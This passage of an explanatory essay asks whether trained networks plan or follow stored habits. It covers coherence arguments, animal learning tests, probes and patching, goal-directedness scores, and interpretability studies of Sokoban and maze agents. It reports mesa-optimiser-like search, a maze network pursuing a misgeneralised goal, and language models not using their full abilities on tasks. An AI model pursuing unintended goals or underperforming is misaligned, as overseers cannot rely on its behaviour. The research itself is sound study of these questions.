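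This is a money pump. If the program preferred B to A and C to B, but not A to C, the dealer couldn't lead it in a circle. We could then describe its choices by scoring A, B and C, such as 0, 6 and 10, and saying that it picks the van with the highest score.

Choices between gambles require more assumptions. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that a system's preferences fit a formula if they satisfy four conditions, or axioms:

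- Completeness: of any two options, the system prefers one or regards them as equally good.
- Transitivity: if it prefers C to B and B to A, it prefers C to A.
- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles, with the same probability, doesn't change which one it prefers.
- Continuity: no outcome is so good or bad that a small enough chance of it cannot be outweighed.

The system then chooses as if it gave each outcome o a number U(o) and picked the action a with the highest expected utility, Σ P(o | a) U(o). If the worst van scores 0, van B scores 6 and the best van scores 10, an even chance of getting the worst or the best is worth 5, so the program should keep van B.

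Yudkowsky expects sufficiently strong training to remove any waste that people could easily predict, leaving a system whose choices fit this formula. But even in the van example, avoiding waste shows much less about how the system works than about what it chooses. The purchasing program loses money only if somebody offers it the right swaps and it accepts them all. It could avoid that loss without predicting any dealer's next offer by storing one rule, "never swap back to a van you used to own", and its preferences would still be circular.

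### Does any behaviour count as coherent?

Rohin Shah objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function, if the function may depend on everything that happens. As *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* restates his argument, not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed.

For example, the robot that keeps pushing against a shut fire door maximises a function that gives 1 to a history in which it pushes the door all day and 0 to every other. The purchasing program maximises a function that gives 1 to a history in which it pays £30 to own three vans in turn.

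One reply is to restrict what the utility function may depend on. If the program's utility depends only on which van it has and how much money is left, and more money is always better, paying £30 to end up with the same van is clearly a mistake. The argument then yields real predictions. But the restriction is a new assumption about the system's utility function, and it doesn't follow from a coherence theorem. Shah argues that coherence arguments don't imply danger from AI without further assumptions about the world or the possible utility functions.

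The commenter who restates Shah's argument calls it technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group, also disagreed with Shah. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) argued that there is a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour, by which she meant consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

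This pressure is plausible for a system that already has recognisable aims. If the purchasing program mostly saves money but sometimes makes circular choices, removing those choices will make it better at saving money. This argument concerns what improvement tends to do, so its strength depends on how training rewards the system. It gives no reason to expect a robot that follows stored turns to start comparing routes.

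The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, raised a different objection in *There are no coherence theorems*. He argued that people in AI safety had been citing theorems that don't exist. These theorems were supposed to show that an agent is liable to pursue a strategy that is worse than another available one unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfying the four axioms can be represented this way. Their theorem does not show that a system that violates an axiom will lose anything, which takes a separate argument for each axiom.

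Completeness is the hardest of these to defend. Suppose the program prefers van A to a scratched version of van A, but can't rank either one against a truck. It might swap the van for the truck and then the truck for the scratched van, ending up worse off than when it started. But it can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up. It would then keep the truck and lose nothing, and its preferences would still be incomplete.

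One reader in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of Thornley's *there are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" because the theorems are real. The reader also thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of constructing such losses. Others said the von Neumann–Morgenstern result is obviously a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that he had defined the term at the start.

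The argument about completeness matters more than the one about the name. Thornley asks whether sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy the axioms. The theorem assumes the axioms, so we can't use it to show that these agents will satisfy them.

### From description to mechanism

Even if an advanced system satisfied every axiom, the formula would only describe its choices. A robot with stored turns can choose exactly as if it had calculated expected utilities. Similarly, a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage describes some agents as maximising expected utility according to their own beliefs, but Richens and colleagues note that one may be able to assign beliefs and a utility function even to a system that acts purely at random. Their own theorem avoids this problem because it recovers facts about the real world, but it doesn't identify the computation that produced the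 choices.

Success would reveal more about a system's insides if the system's size were limited. The world with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of a state, an action and a next state. Storing the answers to 100 bets for each combination takes 200,000 bits. Storing each combination's probability to the nearest hundredth takes 7 bits, or 14,000 bits in all, and the system can then answer any bet by comparing r with the stored probability. A system with room for only 20,000 bits would have to do something like this.

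A complete table isn't a feasible way to achieve competence at every goal. Cifuentes calculates that even if each goal offers only two alternatives, the number of goals at depth n grows roughly as 2^(2n × states × actions). At a depth of 10, the number of goals in this small world has more than 600 digits. But this doesn't rule out compact heuristics, as the earlier arguments about compression showed.

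Speed requirements can count for or against internal planning. If the robot had to return to the sticky door within ten moves each time, wandering would no longer work. It would need directions, but it could store them unless many doors opened and shut in changing combinations. Cifuentes also warns that penalising slow success might make his theorem false, so the present proof may not extend to tasks with an overall time limit. A limit on computing time before each move, by contrast, would favour stored answers.

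Success on goals that never appeared in training is stronger evidence against memorised answers. If a robot has practised only five of the 100 bets on the door and gets the rest right, it hasn't stored a separate answer for each one. But it may have learned the rule "turn right if r is below 70", which is hard to classify as a habit or a prediction, because a robot that reasons "this door opens 70% of the time, so more than r successes are likely" makes the same comparison.

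The two robots would differ if the figure of 70 also affected other decisions, such as whether to try the door when a longer route is open. Suppose someone oils the door so that it opens 95% of the time, and tells the robot. If the robot immediately changes its bets, routes and estimated arrival times without further training, those decisions probably draw on the same information about the door. A robot that had learned a separate rule for each decision would have to relearn each one separately.

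## How to tell planning from stored responses

Researchers can't tell planning from a good stock of habits by success alone, so they need situations in which the two lead to different behaviour. Psychologists worked on this problem with rats long before it arose with neural networks. A hungry rat that presses a lever gets food whether it presses because it expects the food or because it has come to press whenever it sees the lever.

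### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found a way to tell rats that plan from rats that repeat a stored response. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then made the rats dislike the pellets by pairing them with injections of lithium chloride, which causes illness. When the rats got the lever again, but no food, they pressed it less.

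Pressing the lever had never brought these rats a food they disliked, so their experience of pressing gave them no reason to stop. They must have learned that pressing produces those pellets, and combined that knowledge with the pellets' new value. Psychologists call this test outcome devaluation.

The test must withhold the food, because a rat that gets spoiled pellets during the test can learn without planning that pressing now has a bad result. In an experiment from *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had been ill after eating the pellets pressed as much as healthy rats while no food came, but less than them once the food returned. If the test had included the food from the start, their habit would have looked like planning.

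A rat that has been ill might also press less because it feels less like doing anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, describe the usual solution: train two levers that give different foods, then make only one food unappealing. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* reports a gentler version, in which rats ate their fill of one food before the test. They then pressed its lever less than the other, although neither lever delivered food during the test.

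The shift from planning to habit with long practice also appears on this test. López, Soto and Bura (2016) cite evidence that with enough practice rats keep pressing for a spoiled food, though they also cite a study with conflicting results. Neural networks often get far more practice than rats do.

Devaluation can't separate planning from the successor representation (stored counts of where each turn leads), so a companion test changes where actions lead. Suppose a robot has learned that the east corridor leads to the library. Someone carries it to the far end of that corridor, where it finds that the corridor now ends at the print room. The person then carries it back to the lobby and asks it to go to the library. A robot that plans with a map turns west on its first attempt. Robots that rely on stored turns or stored counts still go east, because they haven't made the whole trip since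 the change.

Like the shut-door test, both tests work only if the change is new to the animal or network being tested. Laboratory rats have never had their pellets turn bad, but a network's training may have included thousands of spoiled targets and rerouted corridors, so anyone who gives it these tests has to know what it was trained on.

### The two-step task

Devaluation gives one informative moment per animal. Psychologists wanted a test that would give hundreds, and the most popular such test is the two-step task. A person chooses button A or button B. Button A leads to room 1 on 70% of trials and to room 2 on the other 30%, and button B does the reverse. Each room offers two options, whose chances of giving a reward drift slowly between 25% and 75%.

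Trials with a rare transition are the informative ones. Suppose the person presses A, which rarely leads to room 2, but lands there this time and wins. Someone who just repeats rewarded actions will press A again, while someone who plans will switch to B, because room 2 looks good and B usually leads there.

A planner calculates the value of each button as V(button) = Σ P(room | button) × V(room). If both rooms start at 0.5 and the win raises room 2 to 0.75, button A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.575, and button B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.75 = 0.675. A simple habit learner raises the value of A to 0.75 and leaves B at 0.5.

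In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind reported the planner's pattern in a recurrent neural network. They trained the network on many runs of the task with a model-free algorithm, then froze its weights so that it could adapt to each new run only through its internal activity. The network tended to switch buttons after a win that followed a rare transition. Model-free training had therefore produced choices that psychologists would normally call model-based.

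Akam and colleagues had already shown that a habit can produce the same choices. Their "reward-as-cue" habit uses the last trial's result as a cue for what to press next. It has four stored responses: after a win in room 1 press A, after a win in room 2 press B, after a loss in room 1 press B, and after a loss in room 2 press A. The table compares it with the other strategies after someone has pressed A.

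| Last trial, after pressing A | Simple habit leans towards | Planner leans towards | Reward-as-cue habit presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 (common), win | A | A | A |
| Room 1 (common), loss | B | B | B |
| Room 2 (rare), win | A | B | B |
| Room 2 (rare), loss | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical, even though the reward-as-cue habit doesn't involve predicting where a button leads. Longer runs of trials distinguish it from planning, because the habit depends only on the last trial, while a planner's estimates also reflect earlier wins.

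A more elaborate strategy removes even that difference. It keeps a running estimate of which room is currently the good one and has a fixed button press for each room. Suppose the good room gives a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%. If the strategy starts with an even estimate, a win in room 2 raises the probability that room 2 is the good one to 0.8, and the strategy presses B, its fixed response for room 2. In simulations it earned as much as the planner, and its choices looked nearly the same. Akam and colleagues could still separate the two by fitting a model of each to the choices, but they had 100,000 simulated trials per strategy, while people usually do about 200.

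They doubted that most human results came from such strategies, because people do few trials and hear the rules in advance. Neither reason applies to a network that has practised the task for a great many trials and had to learn its structure from rewards. Wang's result therefore shows that model-free training can produce flexible, planner-like choices, but those choices aren't enough to establish that the network was planning.

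Akam and colleagues found that planning did not improve performance on this task, with a simulated planner winning 55.7% of trials and a simple habit learner 55.8%. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* also found no gain in accuracy from planning. Training a network on the original task for reward alone would therefore not favour planning. When Akam and colleagues made the transitions and payouts more reliable, the planner won 64.9% of trials and the habit learner 59.4%. But in this version, the usual analysis also showed the planner's pattern in the habit learner. The habit learner's values already favoured the better button before many of its wins, and this showed up in the analysis as a false effect of the transitions. Controlling for whether each choice was correct removed the false effect.

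One remedy is to occasionally swap the rooms that A and B usually lead to. A fixed habit such as "After a win in room 2, press B" is then wrong whenever A is the usual way to room 2. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* used such reversals to block fixed habits, and *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* used a version that announces each reversal. However, a heavily trained network could still store a set of responses for each arrangement, and with two good rooms and two arrangements it needs only four responses. The test is much stronger when there are too many arrangements to store.

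### Reading and changing a network's activity

Researchers can look inside an artificial network far more easily than inside a rat's brain. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to read a piece of information from the network's internal activity. To probe for a robot's future position, they would record the network's activity while the robot was in the lobby on many trips, note where the robot was five moves later, and train the probe to predict that position from the activity. They would then test the probe on new trips.

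A successful probe can wrongly suggest that a robot is planning. A robot with stored turns always takes the same route from the lobby to the library. If its activity in the lobby encodes only "lobby, going to the library", the probe can still learn the route and work out where the robot will be after five moves, even though the robot itself has predicted nothing.

To guard against this in their Sokoban study, Bush and colleagues trained comparison probes on the raw picture of the puzzle. If those do as well as probes trained on the network's activity, the activity adds nothing that a probe couldn't compute from the picture. They also kept the probes small, with as few as 160 adjustable numbers, because a large probe can do much of the computing itself.

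A network may work out information without using it to make its choice. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found that probes could read a couplet's coming rhyme at the end of its first line in large language models from three families, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, relied on the information stored there.

A causal intervention tests whether a network uses particular internal activity to produce its behaviour. The researcher changes that activity and checks whether the behaviour changes as a hypothesis predicts. In activation patching, the method Ma and Rui used, the researcher runs the network on two inputs and copies some activity from one run into the other. If a robot heading to the library turns west after receiving activity copied from a trip to the print room, that activity evidently affects its turns.

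This could still be a habit. The patch may have replaced "library" with "print room" as the destination, and the robot with stored turns would then look up a different turn. To find evidence of planning, the researcher has to keep the destination the same and change only the predicted result of one option, for example by making the robot's activity represent the east corridor as blocked. A planner should then go west if the west route is open and do something else if it isn't. The change must also be realistic, because a large enough disturbance can alter behaviour by breaking the network.

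Failed interventions are hard to interpret too. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used probes to recover a rough map of a grid from the language model GPT-OSS-20B while it looked for a route. Patching one layer at the positions where the probes had read the map did not change the model's moves. Patching all layers at once did change them, but only at the text describing the grid or just before the answer. The model may keep several copies of the information, so that changing one has little effect, or it may not use the copy that the probe reads.

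The most demanding approach is to reverse-engineer the circuit by working out which parts of the network compute what, and in what order. Only this could directly show the network comparing options. Suppose researchers find a signal that spreads from the library across a robot's internal map, and the robot moves to wherever the signal is strongest. The signal could be a search for a route, or a stored set of distances that the network unpacks in stages. The network is computing the route if the signal flows around a newly shut door, and using stored distances if the signal keeps the same shape regardless of which doors are shut.

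A network can also have a planning circuit that contributes little to its overall behaviour. Researchers tend to study the cases they can interpret, and stored responses may produce most of the network's behaviour in other cases. Researchers can check by disabling the circuit and measuring how much performance drops on puzzles they didn't use to find it.

### Scores for goal-directedness

Other researchers measure how goal-directed a system's behaviour is without examining its internals. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) ask how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random.

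In one example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right and goes towards it 80% of the time. The goal gives the mouse +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. In the model, a mouse with this goal chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the action's expected score and β is how reliably the mouse acts on that score. At β = 0, it chooses at random. The best fit is β = 0.69, which gives weights of exp(0.69) = 2 for going to the cheese and exp(−0.69) = 0.5 for going away, so the probability of going to the cheese is 2/2.5 = 80%.

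The measure is the average of log p under this model minus its average under random guessing. For this mouse it is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always reaches the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese gets the same score, because always avoiding it is just as unlikely to happen by chance.

The measure deals with Shah's point that any behaviour maximises some utility function, because the researcher chooses which results the goal may depend on, such as the cheese, and can leave out the actions themselves. But the score depends on that choice, so a system that pursues something the researcher didn't think of may score close to zero.

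MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't detect planning, because it uses only how often a system takes each action in each situation. A robot that follows stored turns and a robot that uses a map get identical scores while the doors are open. The researchers acknowledge that examining a network's mechanism could have advantages over their approach, particularly when conditions change, but they consider such methods still too immature.

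Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate effort from ability. A model that builds a poor tower of blocks may be bad at measuring blocks, or it may be able to measure them but not bother. They first test each skill on its own, then simulate how well a model with those skills would do if it used them fully. The score is

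GD = (R − R₀) / (R* − R₀)

where R is the model's actual result, R₀ is the result of random actions and R* is the simulated result with full use of its skills. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's average 17 cm and full use of its skills would give 18 cm, the score is 2/3.

"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. In tasks that involved measuring blocks, every model took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so. Most of the models were less than fully goal-directed on at least some tasks, and their ranking was roughly the same from task to task. These results are evidence about persistence in those models,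 which newer ones have long since replaced.

A network with a persistent habit would earn the same score. For example, one that followed the fixed routine "measure every block ten times, then stack the two tallest" would do very well without considering what an eleventh measurement might add. Everitt and colleagues found a similar problem with another metric, the number of measurements a model takes before answering. Some models got stuck repeating the same action, and the researchers noted that the count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

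Arghal and colleagues combined behavioural tests with probes. Rotating or reflecting the grid did not significantly change their model's performance, which is evidence against the model having memorised routes for particular layouts. It is only modest evidence of transfer, because a rotated random grid is much like any other random grid. They also used probes to decode a map from the model's activity and compared its mistaken moves with that map. On average, 58% of the mistakes would have been correct if the decoded map were accurate, so some failures may have come from an inaccurate map rather than a lack of planning. However, some mistakes would fit the decoded map by chance, because two of the four possible moves in an open grid often lead towards the goal.

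### A standard for judging experiments

Bush and colleagues say that an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. Splitting these conditions up, and adding the tests from animal learning, gives six findings that would support a claim of planning, roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The network's activity contains information about future states or actions that a similar probe can't get from the input alone.
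2. Changing that information changes the network's choice in the predicted way.
3. The network represents several options before it settles on one.
4. Changing only the predicted result of an option makes the network more or less likely to choose it.
5. When an outcome gains or loses value, the network changes its choice at once, without practising the action again.
6. The network still chooses well in situations unlike its training, including ones where familiar actions lead somewhere new.

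A network that meets only findings 1 and 2 has look-ahead. Findings 3 and 4 together amount to outcome-directed planning. Findings 5 and 6 help to rule out stored answers and indicate how widely the planning applies, but they don't always agree with the others. The successor representation meets 5 but not 6 when a corridor leads somewhere new. A planner can also fail to meet 6 if its world model is wrong outside its training conditions.

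The three positions imply different results on these tests. Their defenders have not stated predictions in this form, so the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| As tasks get harder | Hard outcomes demand planning | It depends on training | Learned heuristics do the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future represented | More often, and further ahead | More often if tasks vary and the network has enough sequential steps | Often, as a by-product of good responses |
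| Representation affects choice | Increasingly | Under the same conditions | In some contexts |
| Alternatives compared | Becomes normal | Where there are too many cases to store answers | Rarely |
| Evaluation by outcome | Becomes the main basis of choice | Alongside heuristics wherever good shortcuts exist | Rarely; learned cues pick the action |
| Revision when value changes | At once, even for new changes | At once if training varied the goals | Only for changes like those in training |
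| Transfer to new situations | Grows with difficulty | Grows with variety more than with difficulty | Patchy, and worst for new combinations |

The last column describes the stronger version of the third position, which denies that there is much planning. People who accept planning but think its goals come from the prompt could agree with either of the other columns in every row. To test their view, researchers need a different experiment, in which they change the goal in the prompt and check whether any preference remains.

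Evidence that a network represents the future fits all three columns, so it does little to settle the dispute. A more revealing experiment would keep the difficulty fixed and change the variety, by training one network on a few hundred long mazes, repeated many times, and another on equally long mazes that are always new, until both solve their training mazes equally well. If both networks passed tests 3 and 4, that would favour the view that difficulty is what matters. If only the second did, that would favour the view that planning depends on training. If neither did, learned heuristics would have handled even the varied mazes, though Yudkowsky could reply that the mazes weren't hard enough.

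## Networks trained by reward in puzzles and mazes

Sokoban is a computer game in which the player pushes boxes around a small warehouse and onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and the level is lost unless that corner is a target. Pushing a box onto the nearest target can also lose the level if the box then blocks the only way to another target. The right first move often depends on moves that come much later, so the game is a good place to look for planning.

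Most of this research uses levels that are 10-by-10 grids with a wall around the edge, four boxes and four targets. A program generates hundreds of thousands of them, so researchers can test a network on levels it wasn't trained on.

### A network without a built-in planner

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a recurrent network on Sokoban without giving it a search procedure or the rules. The network's memory has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one value for every square of the board. To update a square, a layer combines the values on that square and its neighbours, using the same weights across the whole board. Each layer also receives a summary of the whole board, so information can travel faster than one square at a time.

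The three layers run three times before each move, making nine updates in a row. Each run through the layers is called a tick. The memory carries over to the next move, so the network can continue a calculation it has already started.

Guez and colleagues trained their network with a model-free algorithm. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.01 for every step. This is mostly an outcome reward, but the point for each box could reinforce pushing the nearest box onto the nearest target.

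They compared it with several other designs on new levels:

| Network | Levels solved after 20 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network with a grid-shaped memory | 80% | 99% |
| Deep network without memory (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler network without memory | 25% | 92% |
| Network with a built-in simulator (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Recurrent network without a grid-shaped memory | 5% | 74% |
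| Network with a built-in tree search (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |

The networks with built-in planning machinery did worse than ordinary ones. A score of 99% is not much evidence of planning, because most of these levels are fairly easy. A small version of Guez and colleagues' network solved about 95% of the ordinary levels even with its memory wiped before every move. To collect harder levels, Guez and colleagues kept only those that this small network failed ten times.

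Trained networks solved about 5% more of the harder "medium" levels when Guez and colleagues made them stand still for up to ten steps before their first move. The researchers tested five networks on 5,000 levels each. A recurrent network without the grid-shaped memory didn't improve with the extra steps. The main network's performance fell by 3.5% on levels with seven boxes, after training on four. The published drop for the network with a built-in simulator was 34%.

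Guez and colleagues defined planning by behaviour. They looked for good results on new levels, fast learning and a benefit from extra time, and found all three. But a benefit from extra time doesn't establish planning, because a network could also need several ticks of computation to combine many learned heuristics.

### Reading the plan square by square

Bush and colleagues trained a network of the same design for 250 million steps. They guessed that it would plan one square at a time, so they trained probes to read two directions for each square from the network's internal activity: the direction from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Each probe chose between up, down, left, right and never.

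The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on another 1,000. They did far better than similar probes given only the picture of the level. Letting a probe read the neighbouring squares as well hardly helped, so the network seems to store its predictions about a square at the matching place in its memory.

Bush and colleagues decoded every square at once and drew the expected pushes as arrows on the board. The arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. From tick to tick, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they met, and several often grew at once. Programmers call this bidirectional search, and it suits Sokoban because both ends of each route are visible from the start.

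The decoded routes also changed when they wouldn't have worked. In one level, the plan first sent a box down a short corridor to a target. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and kept the player from getting behind the box to push it the rest of the way. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that avoided the corridor. In other levels, the plan first sent two boxes to the same target, then sent one of them to a different target.

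Bush and colleagues also added a wall across a planned route after the first move. Over the next few moves, the decoded route changed to go around the wall. This is good evidence that the network was computing routes as it played rather than retrieving stored distances. But these were selected examples from hand-made levels, so we can't tell from them how often this happens.

Removing a wall had less consistent effects. The decoded plan sometimes switched to the new shortcut and sometimes kept the longer route. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones, unlike a planner that keeps comparing all the options.

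Larger tests support the view that the plan develops over time. When Bush and colleagues made the network stand still for five steps in 1,000 games, the plan they decoded predicted what happened later more accurately. They also built levels with a corridor, 80 for each corridor length. One box stood beside a target at the entrance, and another box and target were at the far end. Pushing the first box straight onto its target blocked the corridor and lost the level. With corridors of 2 squares, the network solved at least half the levels without extra time. It needed two extra steps to do so with corridors of 10 squares, and three with corridors of 14. We should expect this if a route has to grow back from the far end before it can affect the first push.

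### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues edited them. They made 25 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path to the boxes, and rotated and reflected these to get 200. They changed the network's activity so that it represented the squares on the short path as ones the player would never enter, and the first square of the long path as the next one to enter. The network took the long path and solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they edited. Random edits of similar size succeeded about 30% of the time.

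In another 200 levels, a box could take a short or a long route to its target. The edits worked in 56% of cases at the first layer, 73% at the second and 81% at the third, compared with 4% to 32% for random edits.

These results show that the plan guides the network's moves, but not that the network evaluates plans, because marking a path "never" changes the plan itself rather than the predicted result of following it. A further experiment comes closer to testing evaluation. Bush and colleagues used 200 levels with a corridor that a box could block. The network could solve none of them without extra time. In one version, they edited the network's representation of only the square at the corridor's entrance, to indicate that the player would later step onto it. The edit contained no instruction about the box, but when they made it at the second layer, the network often pushed the box out of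 the way and solved the level. The network seems to have used the player's future path to reject a push that would block that path.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested similar edits on difficult standard levels, using 24,000 data points. Changing a box's planned direction changed the network's action as intended 49% of the time. Many of the failed edits would have got a box stuck. The figure rose to 82.5% when the researchers counted an edit as successful if it could produce at least one alternative push that didn't obviously trap the box. When they stopped editing, the network usually went back to a better plan. This resistance to bad plans is hard to explain if the network simply carries out whatever route its memory contains.

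Plans appeared early in training. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network after every million training steps for the first 50 million, and tested each copy on 1,000 medium levels with and without five extra steps. The better their probes could read plans from a copy, the more it gained from the extra steps. Copies with poorly formed plans didn't reliably gain. Many abilities improve together early in training, so this correlation alone would be weak evidence, but combined with the edits, it suggests that the plans are why the extra steps help.

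### Walking in circles to gain time

The network has no action for standing still, but Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walked in a loop without touching a box. Their version of the game deducted 0.1 points for each step and awarded 10 for finishing a level. A four-step loop, which lost 0.4 points, would therefore raise the expected score if it increased the chance of finishing by more than 4 percentage points.

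The researchers recorded 13,702 loops on medium levels. Most began within the first five moves, when a bad push could do the most damage. On hard levels, the decoded plans scored 51 out of 100 for accuracy when a loop began, compared with 68 at the same point in other games. Their accuracy then improved by 0.96 points per step during loops and by 0.60 otherwise.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested whether the network was wandering aimlessly because it hadn't settled on a move. When they made it stand still for six steps at the start, about 75% of the early loops disappeared. They also made it stand still when it was about to begin a loop, for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, it then made the same moves as it would have made after the loop for at least the next 30 steps, so the time evidently mattered rather than the walking.

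They also trained new networks that could choose to stand still, with a smaller penalty than for moving. The smaller this penalty was, the more these networks stood still, while the total number of steps in loops stayed about the same.

The pacing may be a habit. Training could have strengthened a tendency to walk in circles whenever the plan is incomplete, which wouldn't require the network to predict that more time will improve its plan. If so, a learned heuristic determines when the network plans.

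### How routes grow and compete

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found a way to read the plan without probes. They inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers and found that 59, which they call path channels, directly represent planned movements. For example, one is strongly active on squares from which a box will be pushed right.

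They then erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier steps, but let the network recompute those channels from the current picture. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, and the share fell by 41.3%. So the network depends heavily on plans kept from earlier steps, though it can solve some levels without them.

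The network's weights show how it builds these plans. Suppose a box stands four squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. The picture first activates the "push right" channel near the box and near the target. Another set of weights then copies this activity one square at a time, forward from the box and backward from the target, until the two ends meet. These weights contain a small piece of a world model, because they represent that pushing a box right moves it one square to the right. The weights that let a route turn are weaker, so routes tend to continue straight until something is in the way.

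Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity. The weights that extend a route also carry this negative activity back along it, so a route that runs into a wall loses its last few squares first and may then disappear. This allows another route to develop.

If two good routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress one another on the box's square, and a small initial advantage grows until only one direction is left. Taufeeque and colleagues demonstrated this in a level where a box could go down and then right, or right and then down. Both routes were active at first, but soon only one was. When the researchers removed the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active. Separate channels store moves for later, so the network can keep a plan for one box while another box crosses the same square.

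The researchers worked out these details in one network, but found the same main parts in four others they trained from different random starting weights.

### Does the network compare outcomes?

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They looked for a representation of each plan's value but did not find one. The benefit of extra time on a level also did not correlate with how much work a standard search program needed to solve it.

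In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, go further towards calling the process a search. They argue that the strength of activity in the path channels works somewhat like a value. Targets raise it, obstacles lower it, and the network takes the route with the stronger activity. They say this makes the network a mesa-optimiser.

The strength of a route doesn't represent its length, even though the network loses points for every step. The network tends to take short routes because they usually connect first. If each end of a route grows by one square per tick, a 12-square route connects after 6 ticks and an 18-square route after 9. By then, the shorter route may already have suppressed the longer one, even though the network hasn't compared their lengths. Taufeeque and colleagues used this dependence on timing to make the network take the longer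 of two routes. When two routes are equally good, a slight bias in the weights can determine which one the network takes.

The network therefore seems to extend possible routes until one fits, and to drop those that run into problems. This is a limited form of outcome-directed planning, because the network represents more than one route, predicts where pushes lead, and uses those predictions to reject some routes. But it judges outcomes almost entirely as acceptable or not, and its choice between workable routes depends mostly on timing. A planner that compared values would also take into account that a short route for the box can require a very long walk for the player.

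The network meets two of the graded tests for planning, since it has a plan that causally affects its behavior and it represents alternatives. The added walls and the edits at the corridor entrance are decent evidence that predicted results affect its choices. None of these experiments changed what counts as a good result, for example by making one target worth less than another, so we don't know whether the network could plan for a different goal without more training.

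### A maze network drawn to two places

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a change of goal in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*. Other researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always within the five-by-five area in the top right corner, so going to the corner and going to the cheese were nearly the same. When Mini, Grietzer and colleagues put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

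Whether the network went to the cheese or the corner depended on the maze. Mini and colleagues took about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the two split, and tried to predict which way the network would go. Always guessing the cheese was right 71.4% of the time, while a simple formula based on three distances was right 82.4% of the time. One of these was the straight-line distance from the split to the cheese, which mattered even after they accounted for the number of steps between them. The network was therefore more likely to go toward cheese that was close but behind a long wall than an agent that chose only by path length would be.

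About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels were active at the cheese's position. In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with their activity from a different maze. The network's most likely move at the split changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

The researchers could also redirect the network by hand. The network has 32,768 values at this point, and raising just one of them often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. But the method didn't work for every location, and it was less reliable for locations farther from the path to the top right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better. Moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

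These experiments provide more evidence about the network's goals than about planning. They change the destination, which would also redirect a robot that follows stored turns, so they don't show whether the network compares routes or follows learned cues.

The result fits shard theory, since the maze affects whether the network goes to the cheese or the corner. It also shows that a network can have a goal that researchers can locate and partly change. The Sokoban experiments instead show that a network can build and revise a route. Even together, these findings are not evidence of a planner with a single, stable goal.

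### What carries over to other networks

The Sokoban network is strong evidence that reward training can produce more than stored responses. But this case has nearly every feature that Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour learned search. The levels vary greatly, the same rules apply to all of them, and the network has memory. Sokoban is also difficult, so we can't tell from this case whether difficulty or variety led the network to plan.

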